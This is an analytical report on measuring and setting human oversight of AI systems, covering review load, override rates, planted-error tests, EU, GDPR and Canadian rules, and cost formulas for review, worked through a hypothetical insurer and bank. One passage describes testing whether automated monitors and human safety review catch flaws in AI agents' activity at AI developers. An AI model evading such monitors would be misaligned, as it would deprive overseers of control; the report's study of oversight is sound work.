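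A short review is not necessarily a poor one. Researchers disagree on whether time pressure makes people defer more to a machine, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, suggests that the effect may depend on the task. A review too short for the reviewer even to open the photographs is much stronger evidence of poor oversight.

### What happened when output doubled

The best recent evidence on how a growing queue affects review comes from a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company reached it in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while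 the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

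At the start, about 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra changes were approved without comment or left to software.

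Changes got less review overall, whether or not they were written by AI. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. A firm that only compared its AI-written changes with the others would therefore have found little wrong.

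It is unclear whether the thinner review did any damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and the reversal rate does not measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The data also come from a single company that was keen on AI and did not cap its spending on AI tools. Because developers chose when to adopt the tools, the effect of AI on output is uncertain, and the main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain per developer. This uncertainty hardly matters for a gap analysis, because the reviewers' load doubled whatever the cause.

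In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers elsewhere, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. These self-reports are weaker evidence than He and colleagues' logs, but they suggest that the company was not an isolated case.

### Overrides and the authority to make them

The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject, is not enough to judge whether review works, because a low rate can mean that the outputs are good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Two claims teams might each override 2% of outputs. In one, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the handlers catch every error. In the other, it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch one error in five, so eight wrong decisions in every hundred get through.

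With *e* for the AI's error rate, *d* for the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* for the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject, the relation is:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The firm observes only the left-hand side, and many combinations of values on the right produce the same result. Similarly, if the rate falls after a model update, the model may have improved or the reviewers may have become less careful.

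Breaking the rate down by handler and time of day can help. If the insurer allocates files at random and one handler rejects 6% while another rejects 0.2%, at least one of them is getting many files wrong. A rate that falls every afternoon suggests fatigue. The firm can also measure errors directly by having an expert recheck a random sample of approved files without seeing the AI's recommendation. If the expert finds 12 wrong decisions in 200, about 6% of approvals are wrong.

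Reviewers may also approve nearly everything because rejecting is difficult or pointless. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of Marsh McLennan, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ask whether the human in the loop has authority to override the tool or can only observe and report. Gaube and colleagues add that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. Laux gives the example of the two Boeing crashes in which an automated system kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. People first blamed the pilots, who in his view had no chance. He borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

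The insurer could check whether a handler has this authority by tracing her last twenty rejections, since a job description isn't enough to tell. The trace would show how many rejections stood, how long each took and who else had to agree. The insurer should also find out whether rejections count against her daily target.

A little extra work can make people check suggestions less reliably, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment. They asked 2,784 people, recruited online in the United States, to check suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables in company reports. They varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right, whether people who flagged an error had to correct it, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. People who had to supply the correction accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Sceptics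 of AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts did, but the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of this.

If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a ten-minute form, the handler has formal authority to reject but a good reason not to use it. The inventory should record how long each action takes.

### Planting errors

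The most direct test is to put known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Nuclear operators do something similar when they requalify reactor staff on simulated emergencies, and software testers plant faults to see whether their tests find them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) sets out what a sound test requires. The firm first specifies the class of error and the point by which someone must notice it. It then plants such errors in cases that it has otherwise verified and the reviewers have never seen. It scores false alarms as well as misses.

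Suppose the insurer plants 50 wrong denials over a month, with a safeguard that stops any of them from reaching a customer, and its reviewers catch 20. The detection rate is 40%, but with only 50 trials the 95% interval is wide, from about 28% to 54%. With 200 planted and 80 caught, it would narrow to about 33% to 47%. Even the smaller test would rule out a claim that reviewers catch nearly everything.

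The result also makes the override rate easier to interpret. If reviewers reject 24 of the day's 1,200 outputs, all correctly, and catch 40% of errors, the AI makes about 60 errors a day and about 36 get through. Across the 95% interval, the number that get through ranges from about 20 to 62. That range is wide, but the override rate alone could not have shown that any errors were getting through.

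False alarms need scoring because a reviewer who rejected 40% of everything at random would also catch about 40% of the planted errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate skill from a mere readiness to say no, combines the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Rejecting files at random scores 0. A team that catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct files scores about 1.4.

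Planted errors can be too easy to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. An insurer that plants absurd denials will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch, so it should base the planted errors on ones that customers' appeals have already exposed. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also be more alert than usual.

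The experts did not always act on the errors they noticed. They changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's output was wrong and in 17% where it was right, a small difference. A firm should therefore count an error as caught only if the reviewer stops it.

When agents act without waiting for approval, the test has to cover the automated monitors as well as the human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agents' activity that reaches dedicated human safety review below 0.01%, so testing reviewers only on the cases they see would miss most of the problem. It proposes that AI developers plant flaws and measure how many get past both the monitors and the people. It also proposes timing how long it takes to get from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to the fix. An insurer could do the same with its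 payment agent, since catching a mistaken payment is much less useful after the money has gone.

### How far published experiments can stand in for a test

Results in the research on automation bias vary a great deal, so borrowing a detection rate from it is an unreliable way to avoid the effort of planting errors. A common way to measure the bias is to record a person's own judgement, show them wrong advice from a machine, and count how often they abandon a correct judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a version of this with samples from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public. On the same task, the West Point sample switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0%, more than twice the public's 3.9%. The experiment could not measure the other form of the bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

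Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. This is a good reason to doubt that Beck and colleagues' results apply unchanged to a claims department. But a claims handler with 36 seconds per file has to work at roughly an online worker's pace, so on this evidence I would not expect expertise alone to protect her decisions from automation bias.

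Research on human-AI teams raises a separate worry that review may make decisions worse. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments that mostly predated generative AI and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Their 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all new to the analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in 2024.

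The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, and those vary widely. They mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, and many of the tasks are nothing like approving a claim. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the authors. An insurer therefore can't tell from the average whether its own handlers help. The average also doesn't measure how well people catch the rare, very costly error, which is often the reason for having a reviewer.

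The insurer can find out whether the handlers' review improves accuracy by comparing the AI's decisions with the final ones on the same set of verified files. Suppose the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 files, and the handlers catch errors and raise false alarms at the rates in *EduPanel*. They would correct 22 of the 50 errors and overturn 95 correct decisions, leaving 877 right. Their override rate of almost 12% could look like careful review, but accuracy would fall from 95% to under 88%.

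## Deciding how much oversight each use should get

The first step in deciding how much oversight a use should get is to check the law, which sets a minimum that a firm can't go below to save staff time. The US, the European Union and Canada each set this minimum differently. US federal agencies, for example, use a single category of "high-impact" AI.

### Legal minimums

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight rules only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists purposes that put a system in that class, such as deciding who receives public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and setting prices for life and health insurance. The Act splits the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

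The provider has to make oversight possible. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

1. understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
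4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
5. bring it to a safe stop.

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other systems, Article 14 sets no minimum time per review or share of errors that reviewers must catch. The duty on automation bias is especially weak, because a claims handler can know about the bias and still have only 36 seconds to review each file.

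The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to supply people to oversee the system, with competence, training, authority and "the necessary support", which could reasonably include enough time. The deployer must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, but a chart records nominal oversight at best.

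None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reason was that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

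Even after 2027, the Act's oversight rules would probably not protect the hypothetical insurer's customers. Annex III covers life and health insurance, not motor. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude claims management from the insurance category altogether, according to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*. Article 14 would then set no minimum level of oversight for the insurer's worst gap. A firm should therefore not assume that a use classified as not high-risk needs little oversight. IAPP advises keeping a written reason for each classification, and its examples include the routing of insurance claims.

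Data protection law may cover the denials instead. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the DPO Centre's *Article 22* reproduces, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

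The insurer could argue that its denials are not "solely" automated because a handler approves each one. But in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection authorities wrote that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends more on actual than on nominal oversight, and approvals at 36 seconds each might not be enough.

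Canada's federal government avoids the argument over "solely" because its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, even where an officer makes the final one, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Before a department puts a system into production, it must complete a weighted questionnaire. The score places the project on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact, and projects at level 2 or above need peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Under the directive as issued in 2019, systems at levels 1 and 2 could decide without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at levels 3 and 4.

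The questionnaire takes account of how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* states that putting the required safeguards in place does not lower a project's level. This is a good rule for any gap analysis because it stops a department from using an existing review to argue that a system needs little oversight. A 2024 version of the guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, includes a less sensible rule, which tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On a question about risk, a department that knows little about its system would score lower than one that had found the problem.

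### Lists of criteria

Above the legal minimum, the organisation has to make its own choice. Datos Insights gives insurers seven dimensions to consider:

- regulatory exposure;
- how easily the firm can reverse a decision;
- how bad a mistake is and who bears it;
- what explanation a regulator, an underwriter or a customer needs;
- the impact on customers;
- volume and velocity;
- the organisation's maturity in using AI.

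These seven considerations are sensible, but they aren't a method for setting the level of oversight. Datos Insights gives them no weights and leaves the right level to emerge from "the intersection of all seven", so two managers could agree on every fact about a use and still assign it different levels.

It isn't clear whether high volume should raise or lower a tool's oversight score. A tool that handles 10,000 cases a day can do more damage than one that handles ten, which is a reason for more oversight, but it would also need far more reviewers, which is a reason for less. Suppose a firm rates a high-volume chatbot from 1 to 5 on three dimensions, with higher scores calling for more oversight, and gives it 2 for reversibility and 3 for customer impact. If high volume calls for more oversight, the chatbot gets 5 for volume and a total of 10 out of 15. If high volume calls for less, it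 gets 1 for volume and a total of 6. That choice alone moves the chatbot from the upper half of the range to the lower half.

Basing oversight on a firm's AI maturity causes a different problem. Datos Insights advises insurers that are new to AI to be more cautious, which makes sense if they don't yet know how often their systems fail. But if two insurers buy the same tool and it makes the same mistakes, a customer wrongly refused by the more experienced insurer is harmed just as much. A firm that rates itself as mature also sets itself a lower oversight target and so finds fewer gaps. It would be better to base oversight on how well the firm has measured the tool's error rate, which somebody can check.

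Reversibility is a better criterion, but Datos Insights is too quick to say that a chatbot response, unlike a coverage denial, is easy to undo. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, so it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

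Air Canada could have corrected the chatbot's answer in minutes, but it could not undo the flights Moffatt had already bought and taken. It therefore helps to ask whether anyone can undo what people do because of an answer. Dinstein and Kim's article for the IAPP contrasts a chatbot that helps people find a form, which may need only periodic checks, with one that approves a reimbursement, which may need human approval. Air Canada's chatbot approved nothing, but Moffatt spent money because of what it told him. The case supports checking samples of answers about refunds, or having the chatbot quote the policy word for word. It hardly shows that a person should approve every chatbot answer, because the sum was small.

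Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, offer a more definite method with two ratings. "Model influence" is how much weight the AI's output carries beside other evidence. "Decision consequence" is how serious a wrong decision could be, taking into account the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error in time. A matrix turns the two into a level of risk:

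| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

High risk calls for what they call human-in-command, where a person keeps primary authority and the AI only supports the decision. This is close to the human-led level on the four-step scale. Medium to medium-high risk calls for a human in the loop, and low to medium risk for a human on the loop. In one of their examples, software that predicts which students may drop out has high influence and medium consequence, so counsellors should review its predictions before acting. Software that schedules patients' appointments has medium influence and low consequence, so staff need only monitor it.

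Medium risk fills three of the nine cells and appears under two modes. The insurer's letter labels are medium risk because the AI's influence is high, since its label largely settles where a letter goes, while the consequence of an error is low. That rating permits either a clerk who approves every label or a manager who monitors the system, but the insurer wanted to know which to choose. Kandikatla and Radeljić are also inconsistent about credit approval. In one passage they write that it typically needs a human in the loop, but in their worked example they assign it a human in command.

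The framework has no human-out-of-the-loop mode either, so even the lowest risk calls for continuous supervision. Someone would have to watch the tool in the Fabric study that blurs people in street photographs. At the other extreme, Kandikatla and Radeljić want a person to confirm or control collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles. If the driver took two seconds to approve the braking, a car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel more than 55 metres in that time. The matrix measures how dangerous a decision is but doesn't account for whether a person could improve it.

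Tey Bannerman's *Beyond 'human in the loop'*, a practitioner's framework from 2025, deals better with high-volume uses. It uses a grid that sets the stakes against the organisation's top priority, such as accuracy, compliance or speed. For millions of marketing emails, Bannerman suggests having staff check random samples before sending. But where the consequences are irreversible, the grid offers mandatory approval to an organisation that puts compliance first and an emergency stop to one that puts speed first. The people affected could suffer the same harm in both cases, so the organisation's preference for speed is a poor reason to protect them less.

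### Putting a value on review

A cost calculation forces the organisation to state its weights and includes how well the reviewers do their job. The expected value of having a person review one output is:

value = *p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *q* × *M* − *c*

Here *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, and *L* is the loss that the correction avoids. *q* is the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct output (*f* in the override formula), *M* is the loss when that happens, and *c* is the cost of the review, including delay.

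The middle term accounts for the harm that review itself can do. Dinstein and Kim give the example of software that removes noise from photographs by fixed criteria. They expect continuous human intervention in that process to cause more errors.

As an invented example, suppose a British bank uses AI for two tasks. The AI releases unusual payments that customers have requested, and 2% of the payments it releases go to fraudsters. It also sends incoming emails to departments, and 2% go to the wrong one.

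| | Releasing payments | Routing emails |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of correcting an error (*d*) | 60% | 30% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | £5,000 | £40 |
| Chance of spoiling a correct output (*q*) | 1% | 1% |
| Loss from a spoiled output (*M*) | £500 | £40 |
| Cost of review and delay (*c*) | £8 | £3 |
| Expected gain from corrections | £60.00 | £0.24 |
| Expected loss from spoiled outputs | £4.90 | £0.39 |
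| **Value of one review** | **+£47.10** | **−£3.15** |

Across 1,000 outputs, the bank gains about £47,000 by reviewing payments and loses about £3,150 by reviewing emails. The AI is equally accurate in both, so the bank could not have decided where to put its reviewers from the error rate alone.

The formula also shows how wrong the estimates could be before the decision changed. Payment review covers its cost once reviewers catch about 13% of errors, so the bank doesn't need a precise detection rate to justify it. Email review costs £3 per email and would save only 80p even if reviewers caught every error and never spoiled a correct output, so better training can't make it worthwhile.

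False alarms are a bigger threat to the payments case. At the rates in *EduPanel* (*d* = 44%, *q* = 10%), each review would lose the bank £13, because it would prevent £44 of expected fraud but cause £49 of damage to honest customers and cost £8 to carry out.

The same calculation can compare kinds of review. A quick look that cost £2 and caught 20% of frauds would be worth about £13, if it spoiled no more payments than the full review. The full review costs four times as much but is still the better choice.

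Several of Datos Insights' dimensions fit into this calculation. If someone can easily repair a mistake later, *L* is smaller. Speed matters because of the harm that delay causes. Volume multiplies both the total harm and the total cost of review, which is why it seemed to be a reason both for and against review. It doesn't change whether a single review is worthwhile, unless the extra work leaves reviewers less time and *d* falls.

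### What the calculation leaves out

The losses have to include those of everyone affected. If customers bore the £5,000 and the bank counted only £200 for handling each complaint, the expected gain from corrections would be £2.40 per review. The bank would then stop an £8 review that protects its customers well.

Some losses can't sensibly be given a monetary value. A person wrongly refused asylum may face imprisonment or death, and a figure for *L* would only hide the judgement behind it. Legal rights also don't depend on the formula's result. A customer can ask for human intervention under Article 22 even if the reviewer's time costs more than the claim is worth. The organisation should meet such requirements first and use the formula only to decide whether to do more.

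Rare, very large losses are hard to estimate because a firm's own records may not contain one. Suppose one payment in 100,000 triggers a failure that costs £20 million. This adds £200 to the expected loss on every payment, far more than the ordinary fraud in the table. Yet a bank that handles 50,000 such payments a year has about a 61% chance of seeing no such failure in a given year, and if it relied only on that year's data, it would estimate the risk as zero. Even an accurate average doesn't show whether the bank could survive losing £20 million at once.

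The formula also treats each output separately, whereas software often repeats an error. Suppose the bank checks a random 5% of outputs and its reviewers recognise 60% of the errors they see. An isolated error then has a 3% chance of being caught. If a faulty update produces the same error 300 times in a day, the chance of catching at least one is above 99.9%, assuming each has an independent chance of being caught. One catch can then protect hundreds of customers, if the reviewer can get somebody to look for the other errors. But if reviewers never recognise that kind of error, checking every output won't find it either.

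Repeated errors are one reason for more than one layer of oversight. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign. They add a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a system designer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy. An entry for appropriate oversight should therefore cover sampling and monitoring as well as the correction of single outputs.

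### Sending only some cases to a person

An average error rate does not distinguish easy cases from doubtful ones. In a conditionally autonomous use, the firm can treat them differently by having the AI attach a confidence score to each output and having a person review any output that scores below a set threshold.

The formula gives a starting point for the threshold. Setting its value to zero and solving for *p* gives the error probability at which review breaks even:

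*p*\* = (*c* + *q* × *M*) ÷ (*d* × *L* + *q* × *M*)

For the bank's payments, this threshold is 13 ÷ 3,005, or about 0.4%, so a person should review any payment more likely than that to be fraudulent. For emails, the threshold is about 27%. The right threshold depends on the stakes and the quality of review, so one confidence level for the whole organisation would suit very few of its uses.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 payments each have a 0.2% chance of fraud, while the other 200 each have a 9.2% chance. The average is still 2%. Reviewing only the riskier 200 is worth about £52,700, compared with £47,100 for reviewing all 1,000, because reviewing the other 800 costs more than it saves. The bank could use some of the time saved to examine the doubtful payments more thoroughly.

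This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs given 99% confidence, for example, are right about 99% of the time. Checking calibration at the top of the range takes a lot of data, because at a true error rate of 0.2% the bank would expect to find only two errors in 1,000 payments. Fraudsters can also learn what an ordinary payment looks like, so the system may be most confident about the payments they have disguised. The bank should keep reviewing a random sample of payments above the threshold, even though each review costs more than it is expected to save.

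Thresholds can also conflict with the legal minimum. If an insurer's system automatically denies claims when its confidence is above a threshold, no person takes part in those decisions, and Article 22 may apply however accurate they are. Under the Canadian directive of 2019, a department could not use a threshold to automate final decisions at level 3 or 4.

### When oversight makes a bad tool acceptable

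All these methods assume that some amount of oversight will make a use acceptable. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the output, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

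Suppose a welfare agency's tool accuses 1,000 claimants of fraud and is wrong about 200 of them. Few people would defend letting it stop benefits automatically. Requiring a caseworker to confirm each accusation sounds much more acceptable, but if caseworkers catch 40% of the errors, 120 innocent people still lose their benefits.

Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

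Regulators have partly addressed Green's concerns. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a provider can't make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The kind of human involvement can still help to show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Canada comes closer to what Green wants by requiring departments to publish their impact assessments and obtain peer review at the higher impact levels. These rules make it harder to avoid regulation by adding a human reviewer, but an agency can still use a reviewer to defend a tool that it should have rejected.

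Gaube and colleagues cite Green and accept that oversight may be humanly impossible in some settings, and that bad design can create an illusion of control. They propose judging oversight by how much harm it prevents and designing the tools, staffing and authority accordingly. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that people can't provide effective oversight, because detection rates vary with the task and the conditions. But they also concede much of Green's case. An agency that has not tested its reviewers has no basis for saying they make the tool safe.

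A different reply is that human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity and with protecting people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. A claimant may reasonably want someone to hear her side even if that person seldom changes the result. But this supports giving her a hearing with someone who can change the decision, which she does not get from a caseworker who confirms accusations from a screen and never speaks to her.

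Green's argument means that an organisation can't always enter one of the four steps in the inventory as the appropriate level of oversight, because for some uses none of them is good enough. The agency should first estimate how much harm would remain after the review its staff can actually deliver. If 120 wrongful accusations in every 1,000 is too many, and nobody can show that a different form of review would catch more, the entry for appropriate oversight should read "do not use".

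## Comparing the two and ranking the gaps

Once an organisation has an actual and an appropriate oversight level for each use, it can number the levels and subtract the appropriate one from the actual one. Autonomous is 0, conditionally autonomous is 1, human-approved is 2 and human-led is 3. A negative gap means too little oversight, and a positive gap means too much. A use marked "do not use" gets no number and goes to the top of the list of problems.

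The hypothetical insurer has eight uses in its inventory:

| Use | Actual level | Appropriate level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims denials | 1: handlers read only the doubtful ones | 2: a wrong denial can leave a customer without a car | −1 |
| Underwriting scores | 2: an underwriter approves each score before a quote goes out | 2: a wrong score can make cover unaffordable | 0 |
| Routine policy questions | 0: a chatbot answers from start to finish | 0: it quotes the policy word for word | 0 |
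| Document indexing | 2: a clerk approves every label | 0: anyone can correct a label in under a minute | +2 |
| Internal meeting summaries | 2: a manager approves each one | 0: the people who attended can correct mistakes | +2 |
| Small automatic payments | 0: the software pays every claim up to $1,000 that it accepts | 1: a person should decide on unusual payments | −1 |
| Fraud flags | 1: a high score freezes the claim; an investigator decides doubtful cases | 2: a freeze can withhold money that a customer needs | −1 |
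| AI feature in purchased claims software | Unknown: nobody knows what it does unaided | Unknown: nobody knows what it could harm | Unknown |

Three uses are underprotected, two match, two are overprotected and one is unknown.

The $1,000 limit on small payments doesn't count as a check in the scoring, because it only defines which payments belong to this use. The denials score 1, even though the manual requires a handler to approve each one, because in practice most go out unread. Handlers have 1,200 a day to clear, and they spend four minutes on each of the 135 that the system marks as doubtful and about ten seconds on each of the other 1,065.

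Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found a similar pattern among employers that use AI to score job applicants. Most called their tools decision support because a hiring manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, managers were often unlikely to review the answers of low-scoring candidates. In the case study, a manager concentrates on the candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. The same recruitment process can therefore give rejected candidates less human oversight than successful ones. For the same reason, the insurer should score the oversight that refused customers get.

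### Why the average misleads

Averaging the gaps to give the board a single figure hides all three shortfalls. The seven known gaps add up to +1, an average of about +0.14, which looks like a balanced portfolio with slightly too much caution. In the sum, the clerk's work on letter labels offsets the missing review of denials, but it doesn't help a customer whose claim the insurer has wrongly refused.

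Using the average to choose repairs would also favour the wrong ones. If the insurer began to review every denial properly, its average would rise to +0.29, which looks further from balance. If it instead relaxed the approval of meeting summaries by one step, the average would fall to exactly zero, but every shortfall would remain.

Ivey Business School's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic*, a scoring tool for company leaders, has a partial safeguard against this kind of cancelling. It rates an AI project from 0 to 1 on reversibility (*R*), on stewardship, meaning clear ownership of the outputs (*S*), and on criticality, meaning the damage a failure could do (*C*). The total is:

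readiness = *R* + *S* + (1 − *C*)

Projects that total less than 1 are red, those from 1 up to 2 are yellow, and those at 2 or above are green. A project with scores of 0.4 for reversibility, 0.4 for stewardship and 0 for criticality totals 1.8, which is yellow, but an override rule makes it red because its reversibility and stewardship are both weak. A project with no reversibility, perfect stewardship and the highest criticality totals 1.0 and stays yellow. Good stewardship can therefore keep a project out of red even when its failure would be disastrous and permanent.

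The size of even a single gap means little, because the levels are ranks. Jorgensen and colleagues order them by strictness but don't fix the distance between them. The numbers 0, 1, 5 and 6 would preserve that order just as well as 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the gaps for denials and small payments, both −1 in the table, would become −4 and −1. A gap's sign still shows its direction, but the +2 for indexing doesn't mean that gap is twice as serious as the −1 for denials.

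The steps also differ in how much work they take. To move denials from 1 to 2, reviewers would need to spend four minutes on each of those 1,065 files, or 71 hours of work a day. Moving small payments from 0 to 1 might mean sending a person a dozen unusual payments. The board would learn more from a count and list of the uses in each group than from any average.

### Ranking the shortfalls

The insurer should rank its shortfalls by the harm they allow, which depends on how many people it affects, how severe it is, how fast it happens and whether anyone can undo it. The figure for denials below comes from the earlier test with planted errors, and the other figures are invented.

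| | Claims denials | Fraud flags | Small payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 36 wrong denials a day | About 5 honest customers a day | About 10 wrong payments a day |
| Severity | The customer may be unable to replace a car | The customer waits for money | The insurer usually overpays, by $150 on average |
| Reversibility | The insurer can pay later, but usually only if the customer appeals | An investigator lifts the freeze within two weeks | The insurer recovers some of the money |
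| Speed of harm | Days | Immediate | Up to $300,000 in one night if the software fails |

Denials come first because they affect the most people and do the most damage. A customer who doesn't appeal may never get the money. Fraud flags come second. Wrong payments are twice as common as wrong freezes, but the insurer bears most of the cost of a wrong payment, while a freeze hurts a customer who may have no savings.

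Adding up points for the four criteria would repeat the averaging error. It is safer to compare severity and reversibility first, then use the number of people affected to rank shortfalls that are about equally serious. But this rule can undervalue small harms to very large groups. Overcharging 50,000 customers by $20 each costs them $1 million, so the insurer should compare total losses when the harm is purely financial.

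Speed is more useful for setting a gap's deadline than its rank. The management professor Hubert Pun, in Ivey Business School's *In the AI race the best brakes win* (2026), proposes measuring "time-to-recovery", the time from identifying a problem to returning the system to a safe state. He compares it with a "survival window", the period before a failure becomes irreversible. He suggests this window might be milliseconds for a live chatbot, days for an internal tool and weeks for a strategic report.

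The insurer should also count the time a failure goes unnoticed. If the payment software fails at eight in the evening and nobody checks it until eight the next morning, it will have made wrong payments for twelve hours, even if the repair then takes only ten minutes. Small payments may therefore be the first to need a temporary limit, although they rank third for harm on an ordinary day.

### Ranking the excesses

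For the overprotected uses, the insurer can estimate how much time it would save by reviewing less. The clerk spends six hours and forty minutes a day approving 1,200 letter labels. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and each wrong label would lead to a five-minute search. Without the clerk's approval, those 24 searches would take two hours. The insurer would therefore save at least four hours and forty minutes a day, and more if the clerk now misses some mistakes. The value-of-review formula would express the same comparison in money.

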